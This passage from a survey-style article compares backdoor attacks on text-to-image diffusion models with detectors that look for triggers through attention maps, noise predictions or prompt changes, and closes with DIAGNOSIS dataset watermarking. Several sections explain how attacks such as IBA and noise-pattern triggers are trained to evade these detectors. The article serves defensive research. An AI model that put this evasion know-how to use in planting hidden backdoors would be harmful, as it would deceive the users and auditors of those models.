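A low score is suspicious. The threshold is 0.00048, so close to zero that the result depends mainly on whether the end-of-text token changes faster or slower than the other tokens.

With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Clean: end-of-text | Clean: average of others | Difference | Triggered: end-of-text | Triggered: average of others | Difference |
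|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First change | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| Second change | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | −0.002 |
| Third change | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Score $S$ | | | 0.009 | | | −0.005 |

The clean prompt scores 0.009 and passes. The triggered prompt scores −0.005, below the threshold, and the detector flags it.

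A second version accounts for the maps' influence on each other. It treats the tokens as points in a network and links each pair, with a stronger link between tokens whose maps are more alike. Each token has a state that changes over time under the influence of the others, as described by a differential equation. The program solves the equation numerically, then makes the same comparison using the states instead of the maps, checking whether the end-of-text token's state changes faster or slower than the rest.

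The graph version is more sensitive than the simple score to the choice of steps. On the prompts that Wang and colleagues used for tuning, its F1 score was 83.5 percent with the best window of steps, but fell to 0.03 percent when a window of the same length started two steps later. The simple score's F1 mostly stayed around 80 percent when they moved its window.

Both versions are much faster than T2IShield because they stop after five or six of the 50 steps. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, T2IShield took about 3.2 seconds per prompt, almost all of it to generate the picture. The simple score took 0.32 seconds and the graph version 0.41. A fine-tuning set of 800 captions would take about 43 minutes with T2IShield and under six with the graph version. A million captions would take 37 days with T2IShield and just under five with the graph version.

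### Results on five attacks

Wang and colleagues trained six backdoored models for each of five attacks. They used four models per attack to choose the settings and thresholds, and the other two for testing. They made the clean prompts by removing the trigger from copies of the triggered ones. They dropped triggered prompts that failed to produce the target, so the results measure how well the detectors find attacks that work.

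The table gives the F1 score followed by the AUROC. IBA is the attack with a sentence structure as its trigger.

| Attack | T2IShield, threshold | T2IShield, classifier | Simple dynamic score | Graph version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 96.9% / 1.000 | 97.6% / 0.996 | 95.7% / 0.981 | 99.0% / 0.998 |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% / 0.889 | 88.0% / 0.958 | 95.2% / 0.992 | 96.5% / 0.995 |
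| EvilEdit | 7.8% / 0.571 | 1.7% / 0.645 | 75.3% / 0.781 | 74.8% / 0.802 |
| IBA | 0.7% / 0.941 | 0.0% / 0.815 | 56.7% / 0.951 | 66.7% / 0.975 |
| BadT2I | 22.2% / 0.599 | 0.0% / 0.503 | 50.0% / 0.604 | 60.5% / 0.613 |
| Average | 41.5% / 0.800 | 37.5% / 0.783 | 74.6% / 0.862 | 79.49% / 0.877 |

The graph version has the best averages, but the F1 scores exaggerate its lead. Wang and colleagues chose its threshold using examples of all five attacks, while T2IShield kept its threshold and classifier from 2024, which were based on only two of them. The effect is clearest for IBA, where T2IShield's $F$ was lower for backdoored prompts than for clean ones about 94 percent of the time, but almost never fell below the threshold of 2.5. A better threshold would have caught many of these prompts, so AUROC is the fairer comparison. The graph version raises the average AUROC from 0.800 to 0.877.

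Both methods still fail to detect BadT2I reliably. In these tests, BadT2I replaced one object with a similar one, such as a tiger with a zebra. The graph version had an AUROC of 0.613, not far above chance, and an F1 score of 60.5 percent, lower than the 66.7 percent from flagging every prompt in a balanced test. EvilEdit, which also replaced one object with another, such as a teacher with a policeman, was the next hardest to detect by AUROC. Measuring how fast the maps change therefore helps only somewhat with small targets.

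The trigger was also easier to detect in long prompts. For Rickrolling, both dynamic detectors scored close to 100 percent on prompts of more than 60 tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that a trigger has to act more strongly when it competes with more words. Training captions are often much shorter than that, but the graph version still scored above 95 percent on Rickrolling at every prompt length.

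They also tried an adaptive attack, a version of EvilEdit that leaves the end-of-text token, the only one the detector measures, out of its edit. The share of triggered prompts that produced the target fell from 80 to 56 percent, while the graph version's AUROC on the successful prompts fell only from 0.860 to 0.828. This simple change therefore made the attack much less successful and only slightly harder to detect.

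### An attack that keeps the maps normal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA) in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. IBA is a more thorough attempt to avoid detection, and changes both the trigger and the training. The same four researchers developed T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis, so they knew what T2IShield measures.

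The trigger is a rare order of word types, so every word in the prompt can be ordinary, as in "His dog in the yard barked at man". Swapping, adding or deleting a word breaks the pattern, and the model then draws the prompt normally. This sensitivity to edits should also defeat T2IShield's search for the trigger, because half of the sentence no longer has the structure that activates the backdoor.

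The other change is a penalty during training. The attack alters only the text encoder, as Rickrolling does, but it also runs the diffusion model and records the attention maps. It computes covariance matrices from these maps for triggered and clean prompts, much as T2IShield's classifier does, and raises the loss when the two groups differ, so the encoder learns to produce the target while keeping the maps within the usual range.

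Most of the protection against T2IShield comes from this penalty. With the sentence trigger alone, the attack succeeded nearly every time, and T2IShield's threshold detected nearly every triggered prompt. With a suitable penalty, the success rate stayed almost as high and the detection rate fell almost to zero. Too large a penalty made the attack less successful and easier to detect.

An attacker who can only contribute image-caption pairs could copy the sentence structure but not add the penalty. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. Their result with the trigger alone suggests that the attack's attention maps could still look unusual, provided the target replaces the whole image.

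They trained four backdoors per attack and tested 100 triggered prompts for each. The third detector in the table, UFID, rewords a prompt and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously similar. The first row gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged on an untouched model. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real photographs; a lower score is better.

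| Model | Attack success | Flagged by threshold | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by UFID | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untouched | – | 9.6% | 6.3% | 15.4% | 19.08 |
| Rickrolling | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.8% | 64.3% | 72.05 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 96.8% | 93.8% | 86.3% | 20.33 |
| EvilEdit | 75.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 19.11 |
| BadT2I | 65.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 40.5% | 18.34 |
| IBA | 97.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 20.82 |

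T2IShield's threshold flagged 3 percent of the IBA prompts, compared with 9.6 percent of prompts on the untouched model. A flag was therefore weak evidence that a prompt was clean. (The UFID figure is less certain, because an appendix gives 14.5 percent for what seems to be the same attack. Even that is slightly below the rate for the untouched model.)

EvilEdit and BadT2I also escaped T2IShield without using a penalty, but they succeeded less often. IBA's contribution is to replace the whole picture and succeed 97.5 percent of the time while still avoiding detection.

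### What the disguise costs

Zhang and colleagues report few drawbacks for the attacker. The success rate was about the same as for Rickrolling, and the FID rose by less than two points. The main drawback they report is that implanting one backdoor took about 22 minutes on average, whereas EvilEdit needs about a second. After 500 steps of fine-tuning the text encoder on clean data, the backdoor still worked for 85.5 percent of triggered prompts, while EvilEdit's success rate had dropped to 12.3 percent.

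A later test found that IBA did much more damage to the model's ordinary output. Chen and colleagues ran IBA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a slightly later version, while developing their own attack, which is triggered by a sentence's meaning. IBA succeeded for only 66.2 percent of triggered prompts. The FID was 48.70, against 24.49 for the clean model, and the pictures matched ordinary prompts much less closely. A user who tried a few ordinary prompts might well notice that something was wrong.

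The two groups' results for Rickrolling also differ, but in the opposite direction, with an FID of 72.05 in Zhang and colleagues' test and 24.81 in the later one. The damage from retraining a text encoder evidently depends a lot on the details of the training, so we can't tell from either IBA figure how visible the attack has to be.

They do agree that T2IShield misses IBA under the usual settings. Chen and colleagues found that T2IShield's threshold flagged 4 percent of IBA's triggered prompts and its classifier flagged 0.2 percent, both again below the rates for a clean model.

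The result changed when IBA was given a target with only one object. The classifier then flagged 93.5 percent of triggered prompts with an accuracy of 83 percent, so it did detect the attack, though imprecisely. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as in the main comparison, the classifier wrongly flagged about 27 percent of the clean ones. The threshold flagged 99 percent of triggered prompts, but its accuracy was only 54 percent. On the same assumption, it also flagged about nine in ten clean prompts, which makes it almost useless here.

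Zhang and colleagues' original targets were scenes with several elements, such as a woman with a hat near a beach. This may have helped hide the attack, since each token's map can follow a different part of the scene. Chen and colleagues' attack relies on the same idea. With a target such as an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars, T2IShield's threshold flagged 25.8 percent of triggered prompts and the classifier flagged 2 percent. With a single object as the target, they flagged 100 and 98 percent.

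An attacker can thus keep the attention maps different from one another by choosing a suitable target, without adding a penalty on the maps. A small target leaves the original scene mostly in place, and a complicated one replaces it with another scene that has several distinct parts.

### Looking at more than attention

Dynamic Attention Analysis separated IBA prompts from clean ones well in its own test, where the graph version had an AUROC of 0.975. That test may have been easier than most, because each clean prompt closely resembled a triggered one, so differences in length and subject couldn't hide the signal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. The graph version reached only 0.783 on IBA, while their own detector, which deliberately disturbs the attention, reached 0.929.

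Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, recorded the latent and the predicted noise as well as the attention maps, and summarised all three at every step with twelve kinds of measurement. They trained a small network on clean prompts to predict how these measurements change from one step to the next. The detector flags a prompt if the prediction error is unusually large during some short stretch of generation. It needs no examples of attacks, and it sets its threshold from the errors on clean prompts.

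On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its AUROC was between 0.970 and 0.992 for five attacks, among them BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling. On BadT2I, the attention measurements alone gave 0.623, close to the 0.613 that the graph version of Dynamic Attention Analysis scored. The latents alone gave 0.595 and the noise predictions 0.629, but all three together gave 0.992. A trigger that barely changes the attention maps can therefore still be detected from how the maps change together with the latents and noise predictions.

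Detection was most accurate in steps 16 to 30 of 50 and least accurate in the first 15. A trainer who wants this extra accuracy loses much of the time saved by stopping after five or six steps.

The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Its AUROC there was 0.927, but only for Rickrolling, an attack that replaces the whole picture. Neither this test nor the main one included IBA, so the scores don't show whether the additional measurements would reveal an attack trained to keep the attention maps normal.

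## Disturbing the model or the prompt during generation

Attention-map detectors examine the model's internals while it runs an unchanged prompt. Other detectors change something, such as a word in the prompt or the strength of the attention, and examine how the model responds. A backdoor links the trigger directly to the target, so the model should respond differently to these changes when the prompt contains the trigger. Adding unrelated words would change an ordinary picture but may leave the target the same. Removing the trigger makes the target disappear.

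### Adding words and comparing the pictures

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is designed for people who use a model through an online service, and it requires only sending prompts and viewing the resulting pictures. It appends random phrases to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates a picture from each version. The extra phrases change the picture when the prompt is an ordinary one, such as a request for boats on a lake, but if the prompt contains a trigger that replaces the whole scene with Rick Astley, the singer should appear every time.

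An image encoder such as CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and UFID computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It treats the pictures as points in a graph, joined by lines whose weights are the similarities. For $n$ pictures $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the graph density is

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)}$$

The density is half the average similarity, because it divides the sum of the similarities by $n(n-1)$, while $n$ pictures form only $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose four pictures from an ordinary prompt form six pairs with similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is 3.0, and dividing it by 12 gives a density of 0.25. If a trigger makes the pictures nearly identical, the similarities might add up to 5.2, for a density of 0.43. UFID flags prompts whose density is above a threshold, which it sets using a small number of clean prompts.

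Guan and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two datasets. The AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion, 0.87 to 0.91 for two versions of Rickrolling, and 0.81 to 0.82 for an attack that implants a backdoor by teaching the model a new concept from a few pictures.

The UFID paper acknowledges that the method works less well when the backdoor's pictures vary as much as ordinary ones. This is true of BadT2I's corner patch, since the rest of the picture still follows the prompt, including the phrase UFID adds. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested UFID on this patch with an invisible character as the trigger and reported an AUROC of 0.452, slightly worse than chance.

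UFID also depends on the trigger still working after the prompt changes. IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, which an extra phrase can break. The original prompt then produces the target while the altered ones produce ordinary scenes, so the pictures may vary more than those from a clean prompt. This would explain why UFID's AUROC on IBA was only 0.137 in a test by Li and colleagues (*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*).

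Guan and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, in which the trigger produces a mix of target and ordinary images. UFID's scores fell gradually as the share of ordinary images rose, but the generated images soon stopped resembling the target. The test used a single fixed target and a small model that takes no text prompts, so it is weak evidence about attacks on prompts whose targets vary by design.

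Other researchers change the prompt to disable the trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives examples of small changes, such as turning "white cat" into "white gato" or "beautiful car" into "beautful car". It also lists swapping letters for look-alikes, which seems risky because Rickrolling uses a look-alike letter as its trigger. According to *PEPPER* (2025), backdoors often survive simple synonym replacement but weaken in long, detailed prompts. PEPPER therefore rewrites the prompt to have a different meaning but produce a similar image, and adds unobtrusive details. This protects a user without showing which prompts had triggers. The weakening of backdoors in detailed prompts also limits UFID, because the phrases it adds must change an ordinary picture without disabling the backdoor.

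### Masking one token at a time

NaviT2I, a 2025 detector by Zhai, Li and colleagues, masks each token of the prompt in turn and measures how much the activations of the model's neurons change. It needs only the first denoising step. Masking "dog" should change the activations a lot because it changes the meaning of the prompt. Masking an invisible character hardly changes the meaning, so a large change in the activations is suspicious. NaviT2I scores each token, adjusting for the change in meaning, and looks for scores that stand out, using a threshold set from the scores of clean prompts.

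This works well when one token carries the trigger. In Li and colleagues' comparison, NaviT2I had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, but only 0.549 on IBA, probably because masking almost any word breaks the sentence structure and no single token stands out. Longer triggers were also somewhat harder to detect in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the AUROC for BadT2I's patch was 0.954 with the invisible character but 0.858 with the sentence "I like this photo."

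NaviT2I can also miss a backdoor that acts too late in generation. In the attack that teaches the model a new concept, the predicted noise was only slightly unusual in the early steps and became more unusual later. NaviT2I had an AUROC of 0.658 on that attack.

### Turning the attention up and down

SET, the detector that Li and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, leaves the prompt alone and changes the attention. In a cross-attention layer, let $S=QK^\top/\sqrt d$ be the scores before the softmax. SET multiplies them by a factor $\lambda$:

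$$R^\lambda=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the layer's normal output. A larger factor concentrates the attention on the tokens with the highest scores, and a factor near zero spreads it evenly. For each denoising step $t$ and layer $\ell$, SET records the mean squared difference from the normal output:

$$\delta_{t,\ell,\lambda}=\mathrm{MSE}\left(R^\lambda_{t,\ell},\,R^1_{t,\ell}\right)$$

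Here is an invented case with one region of the picture and two tokens, whose values are 2 and 0:

| Scores of the two tokens | Normal output | Squared shift at $\lambda=0.2$ | Squared shift at $\lambda=7$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 0 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.91 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the first token already dominates, so weakening the attention has a large effect, while strengthening it changes almost nothing. A real trigger may cause a different pattern, and Li and colleagues found that the direction of the difference depends on the attack. SET therefore learns what is normal instead of checking for a particular kind of change.

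It uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 in the first five denoising steps. It also scales the self-attention, through which regions of the picture influence each other, but records only the changes in cross-attention. The recorded shifts form one long list of numbers for each prompt. SET standardises each number, and a small neural network then turns the list into a point. Training on $N$ clean prompts pulls their points towards a fixed centre and finds a radius $r$ that encloses most of them. If $d_i$ is the distance from the centre to the point for prompt $i$, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

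$$\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{d_i>r}\left(d_i^2-r^2\right)+r^2$$

The sum covers only the points outside the radius, and the constant $\nu$ controls how many clean prompts may lie there. SET flags a new prompt if its point is further than $r$ from the centre, so it needs no examples of triggers.

Li and colleagues support this with a theorem. For $\lambda$ close to 1, the average shift is roughly a constant times $(\lambda-1)^2$, and if the constant differs between clean and triggered prompts, so do their average shifts. But the theorem assumes that difference instead of deriving it from the presence of a backdoor. SET's factors are also far from 1, where the approximation need not hold, as the paper acknowledges. The case for SET therefore rests on its test results:

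| Attack | UFID, AUROC | NaviT2I, AUROC | Dynamic Attention Analysis, graph version, AUROC | SET, AUROC | SET, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.996 | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.820 | 0.996 | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 0.287 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 0.490 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.834 | 65.1% |
| IBA | 0.137 | 0.549 | 0.783 | 0.929 | 64.9% |
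| Average | 0.457 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.951 | 84.8% |

SET outperforms its best competitor, the graph version of Dynamic Attention Analysis, by an average of 9.1 percentage points in AUROC and 6.5 points in accuracy. Its AUROC lead is largest on VillanDiffusion (17.6 points) and IBA (14.6 points).

On IBA, however, SET ranks prompts much better than it classifies them. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.929 would allow an accuracy of about 85 percent. SET reached only 64.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the radius it learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold for this attack. A user who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to correct the radius.

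In the EvilEdit test, the triggered prompts all mention a "beautiful cat", while the clean ones are random captions, few of which are likely to be about cats. A detector could therefore score well partly by reacting to cats, and the test is a poor measure of how often it would flag harmless prompts about them.

SET's results are also very sensitive to its settings. Li and colleagues tried 18 variants, each with one setting changed, and the average AUROC fell to 0.776 or lower in all of them. The number of clean prompts had this effect:

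| Clean prompts used for training | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average AUROC | 0.378 | 0.618 | 0.951 | 0.445 | 0.701 |

They suggest that too many clean prompts make the normal region too large. That could explain a gradual decline, but it does not easily explain a drop to below chance with 200 more prompts, followed by a partial recovery. The result may depend on random variation in training, or the default settings may happen to suit these five attacks. Changing the denoising steps that SET examines had similar effects, with averages ranging from 0.143 to 0.683. Someone with a different model would have to choose settings without knowing which ones work.

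The paper's introduction says SET does well in "adaptive settings", among other conditions, but the experiments include no attack designed against SET. IBA comes closest because its training penalty keeps undisturbed attention maps normal. An attacker who controls training could probably add a similar penalty on the scaled responses.

### Comparing each noise prediction with the next

Some detectors get a comparison without disturbing anything, because generation already consists of many similar steps. For an ordinary prompt, the noise predictions at two neighbouring steps are usually alike. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger can make the prediction change abruptly as it pulls the picture towards the target. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures this with

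$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

where $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise predicted at step $t$. They had in mind an auditor who checks a company's model but may not see its weights. The company would supply the predicted noise from each generation, along with the results for 500 clean prompts.

From the clean prompts, TNC-Detect computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this measurement at each step. It flags a prompt if the measurement exceeds

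$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

at any step it checks. The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most, which is early in generation, and rises to 6 where they vary least. With invented numbers, an early step with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005 would have a threshold of 0.0325. A late step with a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.001 would have a threshold of 0.010. The higher multiplier is there to prevent false alarms, since one high value is enough to flag a prompt. If the measurements followed independent bell curves, a multiplier of 2.5 at all 30 steps would flag about 17 percent of clean prompts.

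The table gives the AUROC on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Attack | Target | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 0.452 | 0.954 | 0.967 |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | Patch | 0.603 | 0.858 | 0.958 |
| EvilEdit | Zebra instead of dog | 0.495 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New concept from a few pictures | Particular dog toy | 0.714 | 0.658 | 0.813 |

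TNC-Detect averaged 86.1 percent accuracy, against 75.1 percent for NaviT2I. Its scores on the patch are the most useful result, because a small patch barely affects the attention maps. For EvilEdit, the clean prompts again left out the animal that all the triggered prompts mentioned. The tests did not include IBA.

The method still worked on newer models, but less well. On SDXL, its average AUROC over four attacks was 0.825. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a quantity other than the noise, so Wang and colleagues compared neighbouring latents instead. This gave AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.921 for the two patch attacks, while NaviT2I was at chance with 0.505.

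Wang and colleagues also tested ways to evade their detector. In one test, the attacker added a training penalty that kept neighbouring noise predictions close together. Detection became less accurate, but the model's pictures became much worse, both with and without the trigger. In another, the attacker trained the backdoor only on the nearly clean latents from the last part of generation, which TNC-Detect doesn't check. The attack never succeeded, apparently because the main content of a picture is already settled by that stage. When the attacker trained the backdoor only on the earlier part, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time, and the detector was 93 to 94 percent accurate.

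Varying the guidance scale is more ordinary but caused more trouble, because it changes the size of the predicted noise. A threshold set on clean prompts at a scale of 7.5 worked badly at other scales. An auditor can avoid this by keeping a separate set of clean measurements for each scale. Someone who poisons a dataset but doesn't control the training can't add the penalty or choose the steps, so those two evasions matter mainly for downloaded models.

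Knowing when the backdoor acts also helps repair the model. Wang and colleagues took one flagged prompt, generated 100 longer versions of it and retrained the model only on the affected part of generation, using pictures from a trusted model as a guide. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 84.9 to 1.5 percent.

### Predicting the next step

TNC-Detect compares one measurement with its usual value. NDDL, the detector that Li and colleagues presented in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, compares a whole list of attention, latent and noise measurements with the prediction of a network trained on clean prompts. If $r_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers at step $t$, and $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the next list as predicted from $r_t$ and the step number, the error is

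$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

NDDL averages the error over short windows, five steps long in the main tests, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole run would dilute an anomaly that lasts only a few steps, and a single step would be too noisy. The threshold is the mean score of clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

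The learned prediction improves detection. Detection was worst when Li and colleagues used the raw differences between neighbouring steps instead, and it was also less accurate when they left out the step number. Ordinary generation changes at different rates at different stages, so the same jump can be normal early and suspicious later.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL was slightly better or worse than its closest competitor, STEDF, on four of the five attacks. On the fifth, STEBA, its AUROC was 0.970, compared with 0.896 for STEDF. On SDXL, its AUROC was between 0.970 and 0.990 on all five. On PixArt-α, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, it was 0.917, compared with 0.870 for NaviT2I. In all these tests, every detector's reported AUROC is nearly the same as its accuracy. This is unusual, but would make sense if the AUROC was calculated from the detectors' yes-or-no outputs instead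 of their scores. If so, it only measures performance at one threshold instead of how well the scores rank the samples.

NDDL changes the prompt only after flagging it, to find the trigger. For each word, it tries several substitutes that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and takes the median of the new scores. Suppose a flagged prompt scores 9.0. Replacing "dog" might give scores of 8.5, 8.8 and 9.1, a median drop of 0.2. Replacing the trigger might give 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4, a median drop of 5.9. Using several substitutes makes it less likely that one unusual score decides the result.

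In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this identified every trigger token in 98.8 percent of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2 percent of those with a sentence trigger. The rates for NaviT2I were 96.8 and 81.5 percent. The sentence was the fixed phrase "I like this photo." rather than a grammatical pattern like IBA's, which has no particular words to find.

### Access and cost per prompt

The detectors differ considerably in the access and computation they need. Wang and colleagues counted the steps for UFID and NaviT2I, and the counts for the other detectors follow from how those methods work.

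| Detector | What it needs to see | What it changes to detect a trigger | Denoising steps per prompt |
|---|---|---|---:|
| UFID | Finished pictures | Adds phrases to the prompt | 200 |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | Masks tokens | About 7 |
| SET | Attention layers | Scales the attention | About 30 |
| TNC-Detect | Predicted noise | Nothing | Up to 30 |
| NDDL | Attention, latents and predicted noise | Nothing | About 30 for its most accurate stretch |

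UFID's total comes from generating four images at 50 steps each, and NaviT2I takes longer for long prompts. The estimate for SET assumes a separate five-step run for each of the five scaling factors, plus one run without scaling.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 8.3 steps for TNC-Detect, but this probably covers only the prompts it flags. TNC-Detect can stop as soon as a measurement exceeds the threshold, but it has to run all 30 steps before it can pass a prompt. The check adds almost no computation for a company that is generating the picture anyway. For a trainer scanning stored captions, most of which are clean, 30 steps is a more realistic estimate.

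In the T2IShield timing, 50 steps took about 3.2 seconds on an RTX 4090. At that speed, UFID would need almost three hours for 800 captions, a 30-step detector about 26 minutes, and NaviT2I about six minutes. UFID would need nearly five months for a million captions, which is too slow for large datasets unless the trainer has many graphics cards. But UFID is the only one of the five that works without cooperation from the company running the model.

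### Triggers in the starting noise

Some attacks put the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. In the usual form, the attacker mixes a fixed pattern $\delta$ into ordinary noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde x_T=(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon$$

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the pattern stronger. With $\gamma=0.6$, the values at pixels where the pattern equals 1 have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.6, whereas ordinary noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

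*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this shift is easy to detect before generation begins. The test makes a histogram of the noise values and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much it differs from a histogram of ordinary noise. It flags noise whose divergence exceeds the average for clean samples by more than three standard deviations, which lets more than 99.8 percent of clean samples pass. The test detected all the triggers from earlier attacks of this kind.

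Checking the starting noise can't reveal a trigger in the prompt, because the noise is as random for a triggered prompt as for any other. The backdoor only acts once the U-Net processes the text. Sui and colleagues worked with models that take no prompt, so their perfect score doesn't apply to attacks such as BadT2I or EvilEdit.

They also evaded their own test by training the pattern to keep the divergence below the threshold, then training the model to respond to that pattern. Nearly all the triggered noise passed the test, and the attack still worked very well. A histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so the test can miss a pattern in how the values are arranged.

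That attacker still has to supply the noise, which is difficult when somebody else runs the model. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for models that generate images from a class label. It trained the model to associate a small noise pattern with the target only during a chosen window of denoising steps, and only for one class. Ordinary noise then sometimes triggers the backdoor, presumably because it occasionally resembles the pattern. On a set of traffic signs, this happened about 15 percent of the time with a pattern of 4 by 4 pixels and about 1 percent with one of 8 by 8, as one would expect if chance resemblance is the cause.

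In the main tests with the standard sampler, the backdoor appeared in 28.5 percent of images of the affected class on CIFAR-10 and 22.3 percent on the traffic signs. On a new set of Canadian and US signs, it appeared in 2.7 percent. It almost never appeared in images of other classes. Windows in the first half or the middle of generation worked, but a window in the second half mostly failed, consistent with Wang and colleagues' result for late backdoors.

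Aiken and colleagues did not run DisDet or UFID on this attack. DisDet would clearly fail, since the starting noise is ordinary and almost all of it would pass. Their argument that UFID would also fail, because the backdoor has many different target images, is plausible but untested.

Inspecting the generated images might work better. In these tests, the backdoor produced images of the wrong class with a magenta square on them. Even if this happened in only 2.7 percent of generations for the affected class, a sample of 100 would have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one such image. Someone who generates training data without looking at it could miss them all. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on images from the backdoored model assigned test images with the square to the attacker's class 90.6 percent of the time.

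## Testing a finished model for a data owner's watermark, and removing the watermark

A painter who finds a model that imitates her harbour scenes usually can't see what it was trained on, because the developer keeps the training files private and many services accept only a prompt and return only a picture. Searching the output for close copies may turn up nothing, since a model can pick up a style without reproducing any one painting. Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given picture was in its training set. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a success rate of only 66.1 percent for the best such method of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with full access to the weights.

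A watermark gives the data owner something more specific to look for. She checks whether it appears more often in the suspect model's images than it would in images from a model that wasn't trained on her watermarked data.

### DIAGNOSIS counts warped images

DIAGNOSIS marks pictures with a warp that makes straight lines slightly wavy. In one version, the owner warps every picture and leaves the captions unchanged. In the other, the owner warps 20 percent of the pictures, at half the strength, and puts the trigger "tq" at the start of their captions. The model should then generate warped pictures only when a prompt contains "tq".

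The owner also trains an image classifier to tell the original pictures from their warped copies. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 50 prompts based on the collection's captions and runs the classifier on the generated images. In the second version, the owner adds "tq" to the prompts.

A few positives prove nothing, since the classifier also flags some ordinary pictures. Let $a$ be the share of the $N$ generated images that it flags, and $\beta$ the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly flags. The owner concludes that the developer used the data if

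$$\sqrt{N-1}\,(a-\beta-\tau) > t_{0.95}\sqrt{a-a^2}$$

The constant $\tau$ is a safety margin of 0.05, and $t_{0.95}$ is the cutoff for a 5 percent significance level, about 1.68 for 50 images.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of unmarked pictures and flags 12 of the 50 generated images. Then $a=0.24$, and the left side is $7\times(0.24-0.05-0.05)=0.98$. The right side is $1.68\times\sqrt{0.24-0.0576}\approx0.72$. The left side is larger, so the owner concludes that the developer used the data. The owner needs at least 10 flagged images to reach this conclusion.

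A direct calculation makes the evidence look even stronger, but it assumes that the classifier makes as many mistakes on an innocent model's images as on the owner's unmarked pictures. If each image from an innocent model had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 12 or more positives out of 50 would occur about five times in a million. But suppose the innocent model draws in a wobbly ink style and the classifier flags a fifth of its images. Then 12 or more positives would occur about 29 percent of the time. The formula can't correct for this, because the owner measured $\beta$ on a different kind of picture.

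To test DIAGNOSIS, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models on marked data and 20 on unmarked data in each of nine settings. DIAGNOSIS classified all 360 models correctly. On average, its classifier flagged 91.2 percent of images from the models trained on marked data and 5.1 percent from the others. However, the models within each group differed only in their random seeds, so they varied far less than the models a data owner would encounter.

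The two versions need very different marking rates. The table shows the share of generated images that the classifier flagged after fine-tuning on captioned Pokémon pictures:

| Marking rate | No trigger | Trigger "tq" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | – |

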